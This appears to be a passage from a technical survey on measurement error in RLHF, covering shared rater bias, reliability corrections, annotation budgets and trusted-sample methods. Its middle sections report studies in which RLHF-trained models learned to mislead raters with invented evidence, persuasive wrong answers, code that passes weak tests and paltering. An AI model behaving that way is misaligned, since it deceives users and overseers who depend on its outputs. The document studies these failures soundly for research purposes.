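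Yin and colleagues used an AI judge to produce a reward, trained a policy on it, and ended with human ratings. Their experiment covers only one round, though, and the experts' choices show which policy was better but not how much error each step in the chain added. To measure that, researchers would need people to rate a common set of responses from every round, including responses that the AI judge and each successive reward model had also scored. Repeating some of the human ratings would help distinguish growing error in the chain from noise in the human ratings themselves.

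## Measuring the finished policy with fallible raters

Developers usually judge a trained policy by asking people to compare its responses with those of an earlier model. These people are often similar to the raters who supplied the training data, and their instructions are often similar too. If both groups like long or confident answers, some of the measured improvement will be bias that training added.

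### How shared bias looks like progress

Write the reward for a response and its later evaluation by a new rater as

reward = V + B + e₁

evaluation = V + B + e₂

B is a bias that the reward model learned from the training raters and that the new rater shares, while e₁ and e₂ are separate errors. Suppose all four quantities are independent and normally distributed across the starting policy's responses, with a variance of 1 for V and 0.5 for each of the others. The reward and the evaluation then each have a variance of 2.

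When training selects for reward, each quantity rises, per point of reward, by its covariance with the reward divided by the reward's variance. V therefore rises by 1/2 = 0.50 and B by 0.5/2 = 0.25, while e₂ stays the same on average because it is unrelated to the reward. The evaluation rises by 0.75, so a third of the measured improvement is shared bias.

New raters still measure the policy much better than the training reward model does, because the model's score also includes e₁. When Wu swapped half of a reward model's training labels, selecting responses with it was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward scores kept rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it. It suggests alternatives including new human preferences, other reward models and factual checks, but new raters and other reward models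 can easily share B.

Suppose training with a KL penalty raises the average reward by two points. These are the gains that different evaluators would measure, and how often they would prefer the trained policy's response to one from the starting policy:

| Evaluator | Measured gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 2.0 | 84% |
| One new rater | 1.5 | 77% |
| Average of many new raters | 1.5 | 81% |
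| Value itself | 1.0 | 76% |

With one rater, the policy's measured win rate is close to the true one only by luck, because bias raises it and random error pulls it back towards 50% by a similar amount. Adding raters removes only the random error, so the measured win rate moves further from the true one.

In this model, two-thirds of the measured gain always comes from value. That proportion may not hold in real training. If a policy can learn to sound right more easily than to be right, nearly all of the gain could come from shared bias.

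### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers could check these judgements because readers without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with about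 34 tests on average.

One reward model for the questions was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
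|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false-positive rate in the last column, which covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose by 18 to 24 points. In the first row, raters ended up wrong on these problems more than half the time.

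The other two columns show where the extra approval went. Raters make errors by approving wrong outputs or rejecting right ones, so if correctness stays the same,

rise in wrongly approved outputs = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approval of right ones fell.

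The trained models' programs often passed every test the students wrote. One program was harder to read than the untrained model's and passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3%, but it passed all of the student's tests. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The students spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the students' errors.

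Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself and had people judge the results on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer choosing between models by approval could therefore have rejected a model that had improved in favour of one that had learned almost nothing.

### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious faults in that paper's question-answering experiment. During training, the policy received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

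With the original setup and the Chatbot Arena reward, they again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the decline also depended on the older model or its prompt.

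The programming experiment had milder faults. The training software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but in the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitated raters who have no time to check a long article. But the raters in their experiment had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they were meant to imitate.

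These faults help explain why the policy learned to persuade, but they don't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers afterwards. The experiment shows that approval can rise without correctness rising when raters and reward share a weakness. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces this result, especially because the programming reward was deliberately designed to copy the raters' weakness. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, so we don't know whether people would have approved more of the remaining wrong answers from the policy that reached 72%.

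Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, offers a mathematical explanation for such results but takes the original finding as given. When two responses have almost equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can change which one the best policy gives. A reward model without access to the passage has little basis for separating right answers from wrong ones, so even a slight preference for a persuasive style could determine which kind the policy learns to give.

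*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### A perfect scorer and a single human

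Random error in the final ratings doesn't change the expected gain in points, but it pulls win rates towards 50%. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers and an AI judge each compared a trained policy's responses with reference responses on 200 examples. The two people agreed on 78% of the examples, and they agreed with the AI judge on about 75%, yet the three win rates were close, at 70.0%, 71.5% and 68.5%. The disagreements mostly cancelled out, but a bias shared by all three raters would have shifted all three win rates.

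Correlations with human marks do need correcting for random error. By Spearman's formula, even a perfect scorer reaches only the square root of the marks' reliability. Dividing a scorer's correlation by that ceiling, which is correction for attenuation, estimates how well the scorer tracks J. Uto also calculates a lower, human level, for a scorer that makes as much random error as one rater:

one human rater = √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the marks)

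On the ELLIPSE essays, one rater has a reliability of about 0.50 and the average of two has 0.67. The human level is therefore √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58, well below the ceiling of 0.82.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) applied the same method to English learners' speech. About 80 trained raters had marked each recording, so their average was almost free of random error. The table compares this dataset, ICNALE, with ELLIPSE and ASAP, a set of student essays. The essay figures are averages over several traits or prompts, and the published essay scorers used slightly different data from that used to calculate the ceilings.

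| Marks | Raters averaged | Reliability of one rater | Perfect scorer | One rater | Automatic scorer | Automatic scorer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| ASAP | 2 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| ICNALE fluency | About 80 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The ELLIPSE scorer looks much worse than the other two before correction, but all three track J about equally well afterward, so most of the apparent difference came from noise in the marks.

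"Single-human ceiling" is a misleading name for the average correlation between one rater and the consensus, because many raters exceed it. Uehara measured this average at 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60, but the median rater reached 0.73 and the best 0.88. A minority of raters who agreed poorly with everyone else probably lowered the average. The automatic scorer still did better than 81% of the raters.

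A scorer can also agree with the consensus ratings better than a single rater does without being valid. One version of Uehara's scorer used only four measures of pausing and speed, plus a speech recogniser's confidence in the words it recognised. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with the consensus ratings for logic, whereas a single rater averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 across the ten qualities rated. Fluent speakers in this group also tended to receive high marks for logic, so measuring pauses predicted those marks well. But a learner who practised pausing less could raise the score without reasoning any better. When Uehara held the overall mark constant, the correlation with logic fell to −0.17.

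### Dividing by a number close to zero

The correction is fragile when reliability is very low. Lyu and Thompson compared AI judges with workers' ratings, but had only one rating for each response. To estimate the reliability of the average rating for each occupation, they repeatedly split its workers into random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The median correlation was 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 2 × 0.049 / 1.049 = 0.093 for all the workers together, which gives a ceiling of √0.093, or about 0.30.

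One of their fine-tuned judges had a correlation of 0.254 with the workers' averages by occupation. That looks poor, but dividing by the ceiling would raise it to 0.83. The result depends heavily on the estimate of 0.049, for which Lyu and Thompson report an interval from 0.010 to 0.087:

| Correlation between halves | Reliability | Ceiling | Judge's correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
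| 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 1.80 |
| 0.049 | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.087 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

So the judge could be anywhere from mediocre to very good, and the top row gives an impossible correlation. Even this range leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.254.

Inconsistent workers may not be the main cause of the low reliability. The two halves of an occupation's workers rated different responses, often to different tasks, so their averages would differ even if every worker were perfectly consistent. Lyu and Thompson caution that the ceiling depends on its assumptions and that splitting the workers can't replace repeated ratings of the same response. For broad families of jobs, the estimated reliability was 0.731, so the correction would be much smaller.

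### What the correction leaves in place

Correcting for reliability removes only the effect of random error, even when the reliability is estimated precisely. In the example at the start of this section, two new raters' evaluations correlate at 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which is the estimated reliability of one rater. The reward also correlates with one rater's evaluation at 0.75. Correcting for the rater's noise raises this to 0.75 / √0.75 = 0.87, which correctly estimates the reward's correlation with J, here V + B. But the reward's correlation with value is only 0.71, so the uncorrected figure was already too high and the correction increases the error.

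The programming experiment allows a rough check of this point, because the researchers knew which programs were correct. Two students' judgements correlated at 0.63. One student's judgement correlated at 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests and at 0.49 with passing all the tests. Dividing both by √0.63, to correct for random error in the students' judgements, gives 0.74 and 0.62. Even after this correction, the judgements correlated more strongly with the flawed reward than with correctness.

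Sometimes researchers want to measure J itself. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked how strongly people associate descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline" with women, men and non-binary people. They compared 16 language models with both a typical rater and the estimated ceiling. An association that most people share is part of what the study measures, so the correction doesn't hide a bias. In RLHF, J can differ from V, and the correction hides that bias.

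### A criterion with different errors

Separating value from shared bias requires a measure of value whose errors are unrelated to both B and e₁. If that measure equals V plus independent error, it rises on average by 0.50 for each point of reward, however noisy it is. The raters' scores rise by 0.75, so the remaining 0.25 comes from shared bias.

Noise makes an estimate less precise, but it may be much less harmful than bias. Suppose the criterion's error has a variance of 8, which is 16 times the variance of a rater's random error. With 200 responses from each policy, the criterion's estimate of the one-point gain in the first table would have a standard error of 0.3. The raters' estimate would have a standard error of only 0.14, but it would centre on 1.5 instead of 1.

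The criterion's errors need to differ from the raters' errors, and using different people may not ensure this. New raters with the same three-minute limit could be misled by the same invented quotations, and another reward model trained on the same ratings could learn the same bias. In the question-answering experiment, the readers who determined the correct answers had no time limit, which removed one important cause of the other raters' errors. For programs, the full set of tests could catch failures that neither the two easiest tests nor the students' own tests revealed.

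Developers also need to keep the criterion out of training. If they use it to choose among many training runs, they will partly select for its errors, just as best-of-n sampling selects for errors in the reward.

Even an independent criterion may cover only part of what people value. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the question-answering model on correctness alone, its answers improved but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". Measured by correctness, this is a clear improvement, but someone who needed to understand the answer might not see it as one.

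Finally, the errors in the reward and the criterion must be unrelated in the trained policy's responses as well as the starting policy's. Suppose that neither measure tests programs on very large inputs. If the starting policy's programs rarely fail on such inputs, this omission will hardly matter. But if training produces programs that pass small tests and fail on large inputs, both measures will miss the same failures.

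## Where extra measurement effort reduces error most

A developer who can afford 12,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 12,000 comparisons, or three on each of 4,000. *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a study of labelling budgets, poses the choice with the same numbers. The better option depends on whether the ratings will train a reward model or test one.

### Repeats or new comparisons

If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). When r is 0.66, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 1.98 / 2.32 = 0.85. The second rater adds 0.14 to the reliability, the third adds 0.06 and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

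For training data, those extra ratings compete with new comparisons. Take the earlier reward model with 1,000 weights, trained on ratings whose error variance is 1.5. If B ratings cover B/k responses, the squared standard error of each weight is about

(1.5/k) / (B/k − 1,001) = 1.5 / (B − 1,001 × k)

Repeats divide the noise by k, but they also divide the number of responses by k. The two effects would cancel if fitting 1,000 weights didn't use up about 1,000 responses, however good their labels are. Rating each response once is therefore always best in this model:

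| Total ratings | corr(J, R), each response rated once | corr(J, R), each rated three times |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 12,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Real reward models can't represent J exactly, and collecting more ratings of the same comparison doesn't shrink the part of J that the model can't fit. This strengthens the case for new comparisons. Repeat ratings become worthwhile when each new comparison is expensive to prepare, as with long research reports.

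Experiments mostly support spreading labels across more items over repeating them on the same items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets in which several people had labelled the emotion in each item. A second extra label improved predictions of the panel's labels only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), where people marked objects in images, repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that model individual annotators, though the loss without such methods was marginal.

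### What repeats do for a test set

When single ratings have a reliability of 0.66, a perfect predictor of J matches only 80% of them, however many comparisons the test set contains. It would match the average of three ratings 87% of the time.

Repeat ratings are less useful for ranking two reward models. Suppose the models' scores correlate with J at 0.90 and 0.80. Their accuracies differ by 3.6 points when measured against single ratings and by 4.8 points against averages of three. But for the same number of ratings, rating each pair three times covers only a third as many pairs. This makes the standard error of the difference about 1.7 times as large, so single ratings separate the two models better. A developer who needs both the ranking and the true accuracy could rate most pairs once, repeat a few hundred to estimate reliability, and use that estimate to correct the accuracy for rating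 noise.

Another option is to collect more responses per prompt. Wen and colleagues found that, at equal annotation cost, this made reward model accuracy a better predictor of best-of-n results but had little benefit for PPO.

The best number of raters also depends on the statistic, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found by resampling real ratings. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another that did the same but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably tell the two apart:

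| Dataset | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, chatbot safety | Most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | Full spread of labels | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Full spread of labels | 1,000 | 20 |

Common practice is three to five raters per item, far fewer than most of these rows suggest. But with 100 raters per conversation, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. Ten were enough here because the artificial fault affected every conversation equally, but they could easily miss a fault confined to medical questions.

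Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring raters' lasting habits makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For the most common label in DICES, the p-value was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters across items, but 0.019 when it drew raters separately for each item.

### A small design study

A design study uses estimated variance components to choose how many raters and items to collect. Suppose a developer wants to compare several policies, and the same raters judge every policy's response to every prompt. Adapted from Stanford AIMS Lab's formula for benchmarks, the reliability of the policies' average scores is

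P / (P + I/prompts + T/raters + E/(prompts × raters))

P is the variance between policies, I comes from policies doing better on some prompts than others, T from raters' lasting tastes for particular policies, and E is the residual. Let these be 4, 30, 2 and 64. With 600 ratings per policy, the residual term is 64/600 however the developer divides them, so the choice affects only the two middle terms:

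| Raters | Prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.71 |

The best number of raters is √(600 × T/I), or about six. Beyond that, the loss from having fewer prompts outweighs the gain from averaging over more raters' tastes. If the developer instead keeps 100 prompts and pays for more ratings, 30 raters give 0.91, but adding more can't raise it above 0.93.

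Giving each rater different prompts works much better. If 20 raters each rate 30 prompts that no one else rates, the same 600 ratings cover 600 prompts and the tastes of 20 people, and reliability rises to 0.94. The developer still needs more than one person to rate some of the prompts in order to estimate the components. None of these designs reduces a bias that all raters share, which the formula counts as part of P.

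### More information from each rating

Rating forms that allow finer answers can also reduce error. Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, but merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such answers. In one of its examples, 80% of people would choose response A if they had to pick one. Scoring A as 1 and the other response as 0 gives a variance of 0.16. If raters can also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and 60% choose A and 40% choose "same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. One three-way rating then estimates the average as precisely as about 2.7 forced choices.

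That favourable case requires raters to use the middle option without shifting the average. The paper suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. In its experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A finer scale reduces the error between J and L but does not remove any bias in J.

Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins, and to the squared difference in the responses' features. An evenly matched comparison therefore carries about five times as much information as a 95–5 comparison with the same difference in features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested D-optimal design, a selection rule based on this principle that picks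 the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about all the weights together. D-optimal design consistently beat the other selection methods with batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. Choosing comparisons this way reduces random error between L and R, but the reward model still learns any bias in the labels.

### Estimating who is accurate

Suppose three raters label the same comparisons, make independent errors, and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so following the best rater alone would be better, but it is hard to identify that rater without an answer key.

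Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two repeated steps. One estimates the probability of each possible true label, given the raters' error rates. The other re-estimates each rater's error rates, given those probabilities. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is:

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

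The method works because accurate raters agree more with everyone else. In the example, the best rater agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives correlations of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The earlier formula for validity from three methods then gives √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.80 for the best rater, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. As before, the weakness is that raters who share a bias agree with each other and so appear accurate.

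Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians describes a simpler version for RLHF, in which each rater has a rationality parameter that is higher when their choices follow the reward more closely. This could correct the imbalance in the earlier example, where the more careful half of raters outweighed an equally large careless half, but only if the model also allowed the two halves to want different things. A model that assumes one true answer may treat an unusual preference as carelessness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has the same risk, because it estimates raters' reliability and the hidden true preferences together, then gives more weight in policy training to the preferences it estimates to be more reliable.

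These methods also need enough ratings per person. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for differences in how people use a 0–100 scale, and it pulls each rater's estimated adjustment towards the group's to limit the effect of chance. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), spreading few comparisons across more judges could make rankings worse, because each judge then supplied too little data. With many comparisons, adding judges improved the rankings.

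### Questions with known answers

Golden questions are test items with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a bonus to raters who do well enough on these questions. In one version of the model, a rater's effort is the probability that they judge carefully instead of tossing a coin.

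The best golden questions are those that almost all careful raters would answer the same way. If 95% of careful raters would give the expected answer, a rater who guesses half the time gives it 72.5% of the time, a gap of 22.5 points. If only 65% would, the gap is 7.5 points, and detecting it takes more than nine times as many questions. Golden questions should also look like ordinary ones, so that raters can't spot them and be careful only on those.

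Raters can choose how much effort to make in response to the contract, which provably makes extra questions less valuable than ordinary statistics would suggest. The company's loss from not seeing raters' effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n × log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 10 questions to 40 therefore cuts the loss by about 60%.

The researchers used reward models to select golden questions and tested them with paid participants on the platform Prolific. The questions revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular answer. This approach reduces carelessness, an error between J and L. It doesn't correct mistakes that careful raters make, and it could reward raters for sharing the reward models' biases.

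### Cleaning labels and dropping raters

Researchers can also clean labels after collecting them. In 2024, Yeh and colleagues built an automatic cleaning method based on their study of the Anthropic labels that conflicted with the predictions of high-scoring reward models. They trained one Llama-3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4 judged the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good in 77% of comparisons, the best result among the 11 cleaning methods they tried. That figure includes ties, so if 30% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 65%.

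Label cleaning works better for mistakes than for disagreements. Only 2% of the disagreements among Yeh and colleagues' own annotators came from mislabelling, while 94% came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds. Changing the labels in that 94% would impose one standard on the data. An automatic cleaner that relies on AI judgements may also add AI biases that a GPT-4 evaluation could miss.

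Dropping inconsistent raters is riskier than it sounds, because it also discards data. The table uses the regression example with plentiful data and two equally large groups of raters. It shows the error variance of the fitted weights relative to using all the ratings equally:

| Reliability of the two groups | Use everyone equally | Keep only the better group | Weight by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
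| 0.80 and 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.66 and 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.90 |

Filtering helps when the groups are very different but does harm when they are similar, whereas correct weights help in both cases. These figures assume that everyone shares the same J. If people's views differ, filtering may also change whose views the labels represent, as the changed verdicts in PluriHarms suggest. The effect of filtering on reward models is untested.

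### A small trusted sample

Reducing random error can only bring R closer to J. In the theory section's worked example, that could raise the reward model's correlation with value from 0.69 to 0.80 at most. Using judges whose opinions correlated with value at 0.95 instead of 0.80 would raise the correlation to 0.82, even if the reward model copied them no better.

Better judgements usually cost more, so developers may be able to afford only a few. Prediction-powered inference uses those few to correct an estimate based on many cheap labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers policy A to policy B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, and specialists check a random 200. On those 200, the judge prefers A 62% of the time and the specialists prefer A 52% of the time. The judge overstates A's win rate by 10 points in this sample, so subtracting 10 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

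The correction removes bias but may save little specialist work. If the judge and specialists disagree on 20% of comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points from the 200 specialist verdicts alone. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu et al., 2026) cites a proof that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

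*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) asks how many items should get an expensive label as well as a cheap one. For random checks, the standard variance formula for such corrections gives the best share as

√((cheap cost / expensive cost) × m / (v − m))

where m is the average squared difference between the two labels and v is the variance of the expensive ones. If specialists cost 100 times as much as the judge and disagree with it on 20% of comparisons, they should check about 20% of the items. For the same precision, this saves only 12% compared with using specialists alone. If they disagree on 5%, checking 5% saves 71%.

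### Accepting some bias in ABC-Align

Methods that remove all of the cheap labels' bias also keep some of the noise from the small trusted sample, and more cheap labels can't reduce it. ABC-Align accepts a little bias in return for less noise. At each training step, the ideal weight on the trusted correction is

bias² / (bias² + S/n)

The bias is the error the cheap labels introduce into the training step, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance per trusted label that the cheap labels can't explain. If the squared bias is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight is 0.33 with 50 trusted labels and 0.91 with 1,000. With 50 trusted labels, the expected squared error is a third of the lowest error an unbiased correction could achieve.

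Frankel and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, training only its final scoring layer. They treated the original labels of 5% of the comparisons as trusted and had other reward models label the rest. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 held-out comparisons:

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with original labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
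|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first in every row, including the last, where the cheap labels matched the originals no better than chance. Such labels should add almost nothing, yet ABC-Align scored five points higher there than training on the trusted labels alone. It also did better with the Qwen labels than with the more accurate Llama ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the method changes training rather than from information in the cheap labels.

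The method also improved policies trained directly on preferences. With 5% trusted labels and 10% of the others flipped at random, accuracy was 72%, versus 69% for the unbiased correction and 67% for pooling. The five-point gain over pooling is larger than expected from the averaging argument, since Wu's reward models lost only about one point when 10% of labels were wrong.

ABC-Align corrects for the difference between the cheap labels and the trusted ones, so it depends on the trusted sample being valid. Any preference that the two sources share cancels out and is left uncorrected, as with Kishore's check for length bias. The "human" labels in the policy experiment came from UltraFeedback, which AI models labelled, so that result shows how well the method recovers a dataset's labels but provides little evidence about value.

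A third experiment, on school mathematics, had a better standard because the trusted reward was based on whether answers were correct. The trained model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of prompts had trusted rewards, and 75.2% when 30% did. Where no answer key exists, the trusted sample must come from people better placed to judge than ordinary raters, such as the readers with no time limit who determined the correct answers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment.
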